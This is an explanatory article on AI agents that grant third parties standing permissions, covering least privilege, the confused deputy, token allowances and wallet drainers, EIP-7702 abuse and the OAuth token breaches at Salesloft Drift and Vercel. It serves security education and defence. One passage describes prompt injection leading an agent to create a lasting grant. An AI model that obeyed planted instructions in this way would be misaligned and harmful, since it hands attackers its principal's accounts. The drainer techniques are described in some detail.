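# AI agents that give third parties standing permissions

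## What a standing permission is and why it differs from a single action

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It acts for someone, for example by reading mail, running code, placing orders or paying bills. To do this, it needs access to accounts, and it can often give that access to others. Suppose a person asks an agent to buy a 25-dollar kettle from an online shop. The agent can pay the shop 25 dollars, or it can let the shop draw on the person's account from now on, starting with the 25 dollars for the kettle. The kettle arrives either way, and the account balance that evening is the same.

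The payment is a one-off action, meaning its direct effect is complete when it is done, and the most the person can lose through it is 25 dollars. The right to draw on the account is a standing permission, meaning it stays usable without a new decision by the person who gave it, until it expires or someone withdraws it. The shop can use it tomorrow or in three years, and so can anyone who takes over the shop's systems.

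The principal is the person the agent acts for. The grantor is the party that gives a permission (the principal, acting through the agent), and the grantee is the party that receives it (here, the shop). A permission's scope is which resources and operations it allows, and how much. "Any charge to this account" is a wide scope, while "one charge of up to 25 dollars" is so narrow that the permission hardly differs from the payment. Expiry ends a permission at a time fixed in advance, and revocation withdraws it before then. Permissions with this structure include token allowances on a blockchain, OAuth grants that let an application into an online account, and API keys that give whoever holds them access to a service.

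The kettle example contains two grants. The principal first lets the agent use the account, and the agent then lets the shop spend from it. The first grant does not necessarily cover the second. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, the right to read a document need not include the right to send it to someone. By the same reasoning, an instruction to buy a kettle authorizes the agent to spend 25 dollars, but it is at best unclear whether it authorizes the agent to let somebody else spend.

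One-off actions can also be unsafe. An agent that wires a person's savings to a stranger does more harm than most standing permissions will. Even a small purchase can go wrong if the agent gets no response from a shop, tries again and orders a second kettle by mistake. But a reviewer can judge a payment by its amount and payee, whereas judging a standing permission requires thinking about everything the grantee might do with it while it lasts.

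Standing permissions exist because asking every time is slow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that agents hold them by default for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to undo. In areas such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, it proposes that agents get access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. Sorting tasks by reversibility is difficult because a standing permission can look more reversible than a single payment. The principal can withdraw a shop's permission to draw money at any time but cannot unilaterally take back a payment. Yet the money the shop draws before the permission is withdrawn may be just as hard to recover.

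### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

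It is harder to say what "necessary" means for an AI agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need. Zhou and Zhang find part of the answer in the choice of plan. Two plans can reach the same goal with different permissions, and every permission in the more intrusive plan may be indispensable to that plan. If the agent has already decided that the shop will collect the money itself, the right to draw on the account is necessary, and a check that covers only the chosen plan will pass it. Whoever designs the check has to include whether another adequate plan needs less, as one plainly does for the kettle.

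A program with more rights than it needs can do damage even if nobody has corrupted it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, the right to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

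A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights for someone else. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Hardy preferred to have the user pass the program an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that a user who cannot write to the billing file would have no such object to pass for it.

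Language models make this confusion harder to prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because nothing inside it separates instructions from data. The post advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the system can do when they do, since the worst case amounts to giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. If one of those tools can grant access, a single planted sentence can lead the agent to create a permission that remains after the conversation ends.

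### Why "revocable" can mean little

A grantor can usually revoke a permission, which makes the grant feel provisional. But revoking it prevents a loss only if someone knows the grant exists, notices the abuse and acts before the damage is done.

It can be hard to know who holds a standing permission. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a user, Doe, who lets another user, Smith, read a file by giving him a capability, an unforgeable ticket that opens the file for whoever presents it. Doe then remembers that the file contains something confidential. In the simplest version of such a system, Doe cannot disable Smith's ticket and can only destroy the file, which hurts everyone else who relies on it. Smith may also have copied the ticket for others without Doe's knowledge, and Doe would have to search the whole system to list everyone who can now reach the file. One remedy, which Saltzer and Schroeder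 credit to Redell, routes each recipient's ticket through an intermediate record that the owner can delete, but they thought it helped only slightly in finding out who holds copies. An agent that makes ten grants a day puts its principal in a similar position, made harder because the principal did not make the grants personally.

Misuse of a standing permission is hard to notice because the grantee's use of a valid permission looks like ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only at deployment. Later, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No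 alert goes off, and every action looks legitimate in the logs because it runs under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

Someone then has to revoke the permission, and people often don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks leaked secrets, meaning exposed passwords, keys and similar credentials. Of the valid ones it found in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The figure for those found in 2025 was 77%, which suggests that an owner who does not replace a leaked secret early is unlikely to do so later. GitGuardian says teams hold back because replacing a secret may break a running service. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma, in which cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the person using it, but letting that person finish may be unacceptable. A publicly exposed credential is about as strong a case for revocation as there is, so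 grants that merely look a little old are probably revoked even less often.

Even prompt revocation has limits. It takes effect only if the system checks the permission at each use, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked and distrusted schemes that reuse the result of an earlier check. It also affects only later requests. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request that a service has already received, and that nobody can recall information a recipient already has. If a request has timed out, revocation blocks a retry but does not show whether the first attempt succeeded.

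### A simple model of exposure

The cost of leaving permissions open is easy to underestimate because each one carries so little risk. A rough model helps. Count one permission that stays live for one year as one grant-year. Then

expected abuses = live grant-years × yearly chance of abuse per grant.

An agent that makes 10 grants a day makes 3,650 in a year. If the grants don't expire, one made in early January is live for nearly the whole year and one made in late December for a few days. Each grant is live for half a year on average, for a total of about 1,825 grant-years. If each grant has a 0.1% chance of abuse per year, that gives about 1.8 expected abuses. If each grant lasts only an hour, the total is 3,650 hours, or about 0.42 grant-years.

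| Life of each grant | Live grant-years in the first year | Expected abuses |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 1,825 | 1.8 |
| 30 days | 288 | 0.29 |
| One day | 10 | 0.01 |
| One hour | 0.42 | 0.0004 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the 0.1% in particular is an assumption. The comparison between the rows does not depend on it, as long as the chance is the same for every grant and constant over time. Most of the absolute reduction in expected abuses comes from having any expiry at all, since a 30-day limit already removes about five sixths of them.

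The gap widens over time. If an agent makes *r* grants a year for *T* years, live grant-years grow as *rT*²/2 without expiry, but only as *rTL* if each grant has a short fixed life *L*. Suppose the agent stops making grants on the last day of the first year. The 3,650 existing grants without expiry still produce 3,650 grant-years and 3.65 expected abuses in the second year without any new decision, whereas one-off payments would create no further exposure once the agent stopped making them.

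The model gives the number of abuses but not the size of each loss, which depends on the permission's scope. If no grant can yield more than 25 dollars, 1.8 abuses cost at most about 46 dollars. If each abuse empties an account holding 2,000 dollars, they cost about 3,650 dollars.

The average also hides how abuses cluster, because grants to the same party fail together. If the 3,650 grants go to parties that fail independently, the chance of at least one abuse in the first year is about 84%, and the damage is probably limited to one or two grants. If they all go to one shop, there is about a 0.1% chance that an attacker takes over the shop's systems that year, which would expose every live grant at once. The expected number of abuses is 1.8 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. Separate grantees that keep their credentials with the same supplier may count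 as one party for this purpose.

A permission that lasts an hour is awkward for recurring work, such as a weekly grocery order, if a person has to renew it each time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the owner give a long-lived authorisation that cannot itself do anything in outside systems. The software uses it only as a basis for issuing a short-lived permission for each cycle of work, after fetching the rules then in force. The long-lived authorisation remains open, but it stays with the owner's own system, and the permission the grocer holds soon expires.

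### Three ways a grant does harm

The constant yearly chance in the model fits some harms better than others, and the differences matter for the choice of safeguard.

The grantee may be dishonest from the start. A fraudulent shop with the right to draw on an account has no reason to wait and can take the money within an hour, so an expiry date does little and revocation will usually come too late. Checking who the grantee is and capping what it can take both help, as does not granting the permission at all.

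An attacker may later compromise an honest grantee, as happens to the minor tool in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario. A check at the time of the grant can't catch this because nothing is wrong yet. The exposure model describes this harm, and expiry helps more against it than against any other. Any scheme that grants standing permissions on the basis of a good reputation is also vulnerable to it. Tomašev and colleagues address this by having the system cancel active permissions automatically when a party's reputation score drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. This avoids waiting for a person to act, but it still depends on detecting the compromise.

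Finally, the scope may be wider than the grantor understood, even when nobody acts in bad faith. Tymshare's staff wanted the compiler to write one statistics file, but the licence they gave it covered every file in the directory. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case for agents, in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice, and the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would deliver to anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they must translate what they want to protect into a very different specification language. An agent adds another translation, from an instruction in ordinary words to a permission that the principal may never see. The gap can be wider still with signed payment objects, because the signer authorizes every sequence of transfers that holding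 the object makes possible (its authority closure), not only the one they had in mind. A short expiry limits how long such a mistake lasts, but until then the grantee holds rights that nobody meant to give, and an audit that checks only whether each use was permitted will not detect the mistake.

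## Token allowances and wallet drainers

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers, and it also runs programs called smart contracts. Most assets on it are tokens, and each token is a smart contract that records who owns how much of it. When an owner lets somebody else spend tokens, the contract records the permission as a number that anyone can read. Researchers can therefore count these permissions, measure how much spending they allow and follow them for weeks after a theft, which no outsider could do with the account in the kettle example.

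### How an allowance works

Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard that Vogelsteller and Buterin proposed in *ERC-20* (2015). The token's contract keeps a table of account balances and a table of allowances. An allowance is the number of an owner's tokens that a named spender may still move. The owner is usually a person with a wallet, which is software that keeps the account's secret key and signs with it. The spender is usually another contract, such as an exchange.

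Suppose Ana holds 500 tokens worth a dollar each and wants to trade 25 of them on an exchange.

1. Ana calls the function `approve` on the token's contract, with the exchange as spender and 25 as the amount. No tokens move. The contract stores an allowance of 25.
2. Ana asks the exchange to make the trade. The exchange calls `transferFrom` on the token's contract, giving Ana's account as the source, a recipient and the amount.
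3. The token's contract checks that the allowance and Ana's balance are both at least 25. If so, it moves the tokens and lowers the allowance to zero.

The trade uses up an approval for exactly 25 tokens. If Ana approves 1,000 instead, an allowance of 975 remains, and the exchange can call `transferFrom` again at any time and choose any recipient. The exchange can take at most the smaller of her allowance and her balance, here the 475 tokens she has left. If she moves those tokens elsewhere, the exchange can take nothing, but the allowance stays at 975 and applies to any tokens that arrive later.

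Ana can withdraw the permission by calling `approve` again with an amount of zero, since each call overwrites the stored figure. Vogelsteller and Buterin advise wallets and applications to set an allowance to zero before setting a new amount. Otherwise a spender who sees a pending change from 100 to 50 can take the 100 before the change takes effect, then take another 50 under the new allowance. An allowance limits only which token the spender can take and how much of it, because `approve` has no field for an end date, a payee or a purpose.

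Granting a token allowance can still be the cautious choice. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lending platform that must move a lender's tokens whenever a borrower appears. The lender could hand over all the tokens in advance, but would risk losing them if someone broke into the platform. With an allowance, the tokens stay in the lender's account, and the lender can revoke the allowance even if the platform has stopped working.

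### Allowances created by a signature

Calling `approve` is a blockchain transaction, and the owner pays a fee for it in ether, Ethereum's own currency. Lundfall (2020), in *ERC-2612*, proposed a function called `permit` that removes this fee for the owner. The owner signs a message that contains the spender, the amount, a serial number and a deadline. Signing is free and leaves no trace on the blockchain. Anyone who has the signed message can then submit it to the token's contract, which checks the signature, serial number and deadline, then records the same allowance that `approve` would have.

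The deadline limits when somebody can submit the message, but not how long the allowance lasts. If Ana signs a permit with a ten-minute deadline and the exchange submits it in the ninth minute, the resulting allowance has no end date. The signer can also set the deadline so far ahead that the message never expires. Lundfall mentions a token called Stake in which the allowance itself expires. An older version of `permit`, in the dollar token DAI, allows only two amounts, zero and the maximum.

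*Signed but Unbound* (2026), which compares wallet signatures for purchases by AI agents, reports that neither `approve` nor `permit` fixes who finally receives the money. The section on payment mandates covers Permit2, ERC-3009 and ERC-7710, which are other ways to authorise transfers.

### Why applications ask for unlimited amounts

A trader who approves exact amounts needs two transactions for every trade and pays two fees. A trader who approves the largest amount the field can hold, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, only has to approve once. Some tokens do not lower this maximum allowance as the spender uses it. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* that WETH, a token that represents ether, is one of them.

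The most thorough census of these permissions ends in July 2021. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) collected all 25.4 million approval transactions on Ethereum up to the end of that month. Of these, 60% were unlimited, meaning the amount was the maximum or the token's entire supply. Another 23% were for amounts so large that they were effectively unlimited. Only 1.8% set an allowance to zero.

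Wang and colleagues also compared allowances with balances for the three most used tokens and classified 22% of users as high risk. These users had an open allowance and tokens the spender could take, whether or not the spender was suspicious, so the label measures exposure rather than the likelihood of theft. About 97% of users had an open allowance, but most of them had no tokens for the spender to take.

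Users had little control over the size of the allowances they granted. All 22 applications in the study asked for unlimited approval, and only two let the user change the amount. Two others, Curve and Yearn, displayed the amount the user wanted to spend but then prepared an unlimited approval. Of nine wallets, three let the user edit the amount. Wang and colleagues also examined about 1.5 million sequences of approvals and spending, covering ten common pairs of spender and token. Users followed good practice in 0.2% of them, meaning they approved exactly what the application went on to spend or revoked the allowance after the last use. This test is strict, since someone who approves 100 tokens and spends 99 fails it. But a looser test would probably not have changed the result much, because nearly all of the simple sequences (one approval followed by spending) began with an unlimited approval.

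Newer figures are less complete. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser-extension wallets, counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025. The practice clearly continued, but the count does not show whether it had become less common without the total number of approvals in that year.

Unlimited approval is harder to justify for an AI agent than for a person. Exact approvals require a second transaction for each trade, which people find annoying to confirm. An agent can calculate and approve the exact amount every time, so the only remaining drawback is the extra fee. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and on the application, which will usually offer it the same unlimited default it offers people.

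### A hijacked website and a faulty contract

Badger was an application for earning a return on crypto deposits. On 2 December 2021, an attacker altered its website so that users granted token allowances to addresses the attacker had inserted. Those allowances let the attacker take the tokens by calling `transferFrom`. Wang and colleagues put the loss at $120 million.

The thieves did not need a flaw in Badger's contracts or in the token standard. Users were on the right website, so checking the web address would not have helped. A careful user could have compared the spender in the approval request with Badger's known contracts, but only two of the nine wallets that Wang and colleagues examined displayed the spender.

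In the Multichain theft of January 2022, the grantee was honest. Multichain ran a service for moving tokens between blockchains, and many users had given its contract open allowances. The contract had a function that accepted a signed permit, passed it to the token's contract for checking and moved the owner's tokens if the call returned no error. WETH has no `permit` function, but its contract accepts calls to missing functions without reporting an error. An attacker could therefore name any WETH owner with an open allowance, supply a worthless signature and have Multichain's contract send the owner's tokens to an address the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues put the loss at about 44 million dollars.

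The victims' only part in the theft was an approval they had given earlier for an ordinary purpose. Ruaro and colleagues describe flaws of this type as confused deputies. Multichain's contract closely resembles Hardy's compiler because it had its own right to move the tokens and used it on a stranger's instructions.

Ruaro and colleagues estimate that attackers have stolen over $65 million through such flaws since 2020. They built a tool that looks for contracts where an outsider can control a `transferFrom` call, and ran it on 424,676 contracts that had at some point received an allowance. It flagged 32,582 as possibly vulnerable and produced a working attack on 410. Those attacks could have taken about $3.4 million at the time, which is modest for the whole of Ethereum, but the amount at risk grows whenever someone deposits tokens in an exposed account. A 2026 theft from users of SwapNet,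 a trading service, also exploited a contract flaw, but it is poorly documented. SwapNet had not yet published a full technical account, according to a news report carried by the crypto exchange MEXC.

Unlimited allowances made some of these thefts worse. In 2020 an application called UniCat promised high returns on deposits of a token called UNI and then used a hidden function to steal from its users. Wang and colleagues point out that it could take UNI that users had never deposited, because the allowances were unlimited. Approving only the deposit amount would have limited each user's loss to that amount.

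### What happens to allowances after a theft

Once a flaw is public, the company can repair or disable the contract, and each owner can revoke the allowance. Sheng and colleagues tracked both responses for 30 days after disclosure, following 403 combinations of owner, token and spender from six incidents. They then checked their method on two more incidents, including Multichain.

Companies often disabled faulty functions quickly. In 2024, Socket and LiFi, two services that route tokens between exchanges and blockchains, did so within 6 and 24 minutes of disclosure, respectively. Their users mostly left their allowances in place. Within the month, owners had set to zero nine of 37 sampled allowances that were open at Socket and two of 81 at LiFi. These users were not necessarily careless, since both companies had repaired their contracts at the same address and people kept using them.

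Owners revoked allowances much more thoroughly after the October 2023 attack on Unibot, a trading service. They set all 44 open allowances in the sample to zero, half of them within about 5 hours and 35 minutes and the last after nearly 21 hours. The attacker was still faster than that. One wallet's owner bought back the stolen tokens twice while the old allowance was open, and lost them again after 60 and 84 seconds. The researchers already knew of this wallet before they drew their sample, and they found no repeat theft among wallets new to them, so the case is evidence that repeat theft can happen, but not of how often it does.

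Multichain's users were slower to close their allowances. Of 20 sampled combinations of owner and WETH allowance, 19 were open before the disclosure and 11 were still open 30 days after it. The accounts behind those 11 allowances held no WETH on that day, so a tool that calculates how much a spender could take would have displayed zero for each. More than 13 days after the disclosure, 1.4 WETH arrived in one sampled account and left through the old contract in the next transaction. Both transactions were in the same block, the batch in which Ethereum processes transactions, and the account's balance was zero before and after that block. Sheng and colleagues could not establish whether the transfer was a theft or a rescue.

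The researchers conclude that responders should keep watching an allowance, even if the account is empty, until the allowance is zero or there is proof that the company has closed the faulty function. They tested this rule at four points in time, for a total of 1,612 decisions. Watching every open allowance kept 1,023 items on the list. Using what the researchers later learned about the repairs cut that number to 176, but using only evidence they could confirm was available at the time left it at 1,023. Owners presumably had no better information about which allowances were still dangerous, so revoking was the safe course.

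### How a wallet drainer works

A wallet drainer is software that tricks people into signing away rights over their crypto assets and then takes the assets. Its developers usually rent it out for a share of the proceeds, and the customers set up fake websites and find victims.

Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* (2025) traces one such campaign from January 2025. Crypto projects often run their support groups on the chat service Discord. A group that stops paying for its custom invitation link can lose it, and the attackers registered lapsed links for their own groups. Visitors who followed an old link from a project's real website arrived in a convincing copy of a Discord group, where a fake bot asked them to verify their holdings. The genuine bot, Collab.Land, also asks for a wallet signature, so even experienced users had reason to expect the request.

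The bot sent the visitor to a fake website. Once the visitor connected a wallet, the drainer's script checked whether it held anything worth taking. The script then requested a signature that either transferred assets directly or gave an unlimited allowance to a contract the operators controlled. That contract called `transferFrom` and split the tokens in the same transaction, sending 15% to 20% to the developers and the rest to their customer. If the victim had too little ether to pay for an approval, the script could request a permit-style signature, which costs the victim nothing.

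Wallets try to block this by warning about addresses known to belong to thieves. Inferno's operators typically abandoned a contract within a day and put up another with the same code, and Check Point Research found more than 500 of them on Ethereum. In another variant, the operators work out a contract's address in advance, get the victim to send tokens there, and only then create the contract, which forwards the tokens. No blacklist can contain the address before its first use, and by the time one does, the tokens have already been forwarded.

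In November 2023, Inferno's developers announced that they were closing down. But between September 2024 and March 2025, Check Point Research counted more than 30,000 victims and at least 9 million dollars in losses, an average of about 300 dollars per victim. The loss estimate covers only widely traded assets on a few blockchains.

As with the fraudulent shop, expiry and revocation usually come too late. Revoking is still worthwhile because an unlimited allowance remains in force after the thief has emptied the account, so the thief can also take later deposits.

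### What the fall in losses shows

Scam Sniffer, a company that sells protection against such scams, publishes the most widely used loss figures. Its latest annual total is for 2025.

| Year | Losses (million dollars) | Victims | Average loss (dollars) | Thefts of at least 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 295 | 324,000 | 910 | 13 |
| 2024 | 494 | 332,000 | 1,488 | 30 |
| 2025 | 83.85 | 106,106 | 790 | 11 |

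The totals cover thefts by drainers on phishing websites, on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. They leave out contract exploits, exchange hacks and thefts of secret keys, and they miss unreported cases. They would not include a theft like Multichain's, or probably one like Badger's. They also leave out the February 2025 theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, which was 17 times the year's drainer total.

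The totals also include some thefts that involved no standing permission. In the 2025 thefts of at least 1 million dollars, thieves took about 68% of the money through various kinds of allowances and 21% through direct transfers. In 2024, they took nearly a third of the money in thefts of that size through signatures that changed the owner of a contract, mostly from one victim who lost 55 million dollars.

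Phishing losses fell by 83% from 2024 to 2025. Scam Sniffer attributes this to the market, because more people trade when prices rise and some fraction of them get caught. Losses were highest in the third quarter of 2025, at $31 million, when the price of ether rose most. They fell to $13 million in the fourth quarter as the market cooled. The annual drop may therefore not mean that people have started to give narrower permissions.

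The market explains the swings within 2025 better than it explains the drop from 2024. Even during the rally, losses were well below the 51 million dollars of the last quarter of 2024, which Scam Sniffer's *Web3 Phishing Attacks* had described as a marked decline. Even without the thefts of 1 million dollars or more, losses fell by about 81%, from 323 million dollars to 61 million, so a few very large thefts do not explain the drop either.

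Better wallet warnings may have helped reduce drainer losses. Some large drainer operations also closed or claimed to, although competitors took over their business and Inferno did not really retire. Scam Sniffer suspects that some attackers have switched to stealing secret keys, which its totals do not record. Each of these changes could reduce drainer losses without narrowing any existing allowance. The drainer totals do not measure the share of approvals that are unlimited or the number left open, and a fall in either would be better evidence that permissions have become safer.

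### Handing over the whole account

An allowance covers one token and one spender. Since May 2025, a change to Ethereum called EIP-7702 has let users grant far more with one signature. An ordinary account has a balance and a secret key but no program. Its owner can now sign an authorization that points the account to an existing contract. From then on, any call to the account runs that contract's code with the account's powers, including the power to move everything in it.

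Wallets such as MetaMask and Trust Wallet use EIP-7702 for convenience, to combine several steps in one transaction or let somebody else pay the fee. It could also make allowances safer, since a wallet can approve an exact amount, make the trade and reset the allowance to zero in one transaction.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack*, explain why this kind of authorization also attracts thieves. It contains little more than the contract's address, which doesn't show the signer what the code does. Wallets typically display the outer transaction but not the list of authorizations inside it. The installed code stays until the owner replaces or removes it, even if the rest of the transaction that installed it fails. An owner can also sign an authorization that is valid on every compatible blockchain. In a test on a simulated network, Qi and colleagues installed malicious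 code that emptied an account when its owner made a routine transfer. They then triggered the code again from outside the account, and a third time when an unrelated contract sent the account money.

Thieves were quick to use it. Scam Sniffer recorded two large cases in August 2025 in which attackers bundled several harmful operations into one signature. The losses were $1.54 million and $1 million.

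A quieter and far more common abuse is the sweeper, a contract that forwards any ether arriving in an account to the attacker. In *Who Swept My ETH?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 6.68 million valid EIP-7702 authorizations from May 2025 to February 2026 and found that about 70% pointed to sweepers. Using a different count, *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* (USENIX Security, 2026) linked over 63% of authorization transactions to attacks.

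The losses are much smaller than these percentages suggest. The sweepers took 122.98 ether from 5,745 victims in ten months, while the attackers spent up to 49 ether on fees. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 608,000 accounts that pointed to a sweeper lost anything to one. Many of the authorizations probably came from attackers who already had the accounts' secret keys, not from deceived owners. When malicious authorizations jumped in October 2025, attackers were working through lists of leaked keys, and 4,050 of the 4,189 accounts on one list received malicious authorizations during that surge. One account whose key is public received 96,745 of the authorizations because rival thieves kept replacing each other's code.

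Anyone with an account's secret key can already take what is in the account. The installed code automatically takes later deposits too, so the thief doesn't have to watch for them. In July 2025, one person sent 11.9 ether to such an account and the code forwarded all of it, about a tenth of everything Li and colleagues recorded. The sender may not have known that the account was compromised.

Only 0.2% of the malicious authorizations ended with the removal of the code, while in 83.5% of cases another malicious contract replaced it. If the key has leaked, the owner has to abandon the account, because the thief can sign a new authorization as soon as the code is removed.

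### What revocation tools and wallet warnings miss

Websites such as revoke.cash list an account's open allowances and let the owner set each one to zero. Each revocation is a transaction with a fee, and the owner needs a separate one for each pair of token and spender unless the wallet can combine them. An owner with forty old allowances that may not matter may reasonably put off revoking them.

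A list of allowances also omits signed permits that nobody has submitted, because the blockchain has no record of them yet. Ana could check her account, find no allowances and still lose her tokens the next day to a permit she signed last week. If she knows about the permit, she can cancel it, for example by submitting it herself, which uses up its serial number, and then setting the resulting allowance to zero. The list also omits code installed under EIP-7702, because that code is not an allowance.

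Warnings at the moment of signing would be more useful, because a drainer has to be stopped before the user signs, but they are unreliable. *WalletProbe* found 29 wallet extensions whose approval alerts an attacker could suppress, in some cases by leaving out the two characters that normally begin the transaction data. Twenty had a related weakness: they warned about one way of granting unlimited access but not about another with the same effect. Many wallets also simulate a transaction and display the expected result, but Scam Sniffer reports that drainers have found ways to make the simulation misleading.

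Even a perfect warning system would not have stopped Multichain's users from signing, because the contract they approved belonged to the company they meant to deal with and its flaw was not yet public. Approving only the exact amount of the transfer would have protected them, since no allowance would have remained afterward.

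## OAuth grants: the Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches

AI tools that write someone's emails or update a company's sales records depend on OAuth grants, which let an application into an online account without the account's password. No public ledger records these grants, so outsiders usually learn of one only after something goes wrong. In two large breaches, disclosed in August 2025 and April 2026, attackers stole the credentials that AI tools held for their users and used them to enter the users' accounts.

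### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose Ana wants an AI writing tool to draft replies in her Google mailbox.

1. The tool sends Ana's browser to Google with a list of scopes, which is OAuth's name for the individual permissions an application can request. One scope might cover reading mail and another editing files.
2. Ana logs in to Google with her password and any second factor, such as a code on her phone. Google displays a consent screen that names the tool and lists the scopes.
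3. Ana clicks "Allow". Google sends the tool a one-time code by way of her browser, and the tool exchanges the code for two secret strings, an access token and a refresh token.
4. The tool attaches the access token to each request it makes. This token typically expires after about an hour, and the tool then uses the refresh token to get a new one.

Ana takes no part in the renewal. The one-hour limit reduces the harm from a leaked access token, but the grant lasts as long as the refresh token, which can work until someone revokes it. Agarwal, of the security company Averlon, explains that the application keeps both tokens on its own servers so it can call Google on the user's behalf. A breach of those servers could therefore expose Ana's mailbox.

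A grant can survive a password change because Ana needed her password only to log in at step 2. After that, Google checks the token. OAuth doesn't require a service to cancel grants when a password changes, though a service can choose to, and Google does for some grants that cover Gmail. A thief with a stolen token also avoids the second factor, because he never has to log in. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them. Many services also ask for the application's own secret before renewing an access token, but a thief who has broken into the application's servers may find that secret there too.

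Scopes can cover more than users expect. Push Security (2026), which sells software for controlling OAuth grants, gives the example of Google's full Drive scope. That scope lets an application read and change everything the user can see in Drive, including files colleagues have shared.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records. Each connection was an OAuth grant, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens.

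The attackers started in Salesloft's GitHub account. They had access to it from March to June 2025, and they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to a Salesloft statement in SecurityWeek (2025). The Record reported that they also explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They eventually reached the servers that Drift rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where they stole customers' tokens. Drift's customers could not see any of this from their own accounts.

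*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security staff (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers first counted each company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then exported records, using queries for up to 10,000 support cases at a time. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained.

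They then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting these credentials was the attackers' main aim. Customer records presumably contain credentials because people paste them into support requests. Permission to read sales records could therefore lead to access to a company's servers, which nobody had granted to Drift.

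CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports a Google analyst's statement that the company knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce spoke at the time of a "small number of customers". A second analyst said the attack spread so widely because a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. In the exposure model's terms, hundreds of grants to one party failed together. Google's investigators had not yet seen anyone use the credentials found in the stolen data, but they said this only days after the first public report.

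On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection. Google said the attacks then stopped. The two companies did not need to work out which tokens the thieves had copied, or wait for hundreds of customers to act. Being able to revoke all access centrally is a large advantage over token allowances, which each owner has to revoke separately.

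The revocation did not cover Drift's other connections. On 9 August the attackers had used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations. Google confirmed this only on 28 August and revoked those tokens. Until then, Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

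Revoking Drift's tokens also left the passwords and keys in the copied records valid. Each company had to search its own data for them and replace each one at the service that issued it.

### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. Its customers store settings there called environment variables, which often include database passwords and API keys for other services. In April 2026, Vercel disclosed that an attacker had read some of these variables after entering through an AI tool made by another company, Context.ai.

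The tool was the AI Office Suite, a consumer product that used agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Willing (2026) writes in *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* that the permissions were meant for tasks such as writing emails and creating documents.

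In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. Before the shutdown, the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users. Context.ai learned this in April, partly from Vercel. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, believes the intruder got in with passwords taken from a Context.ai employee's computer. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the malware infection on that computer to 17 February. Context.ai has not confirmed Hudson Rock's explanation.

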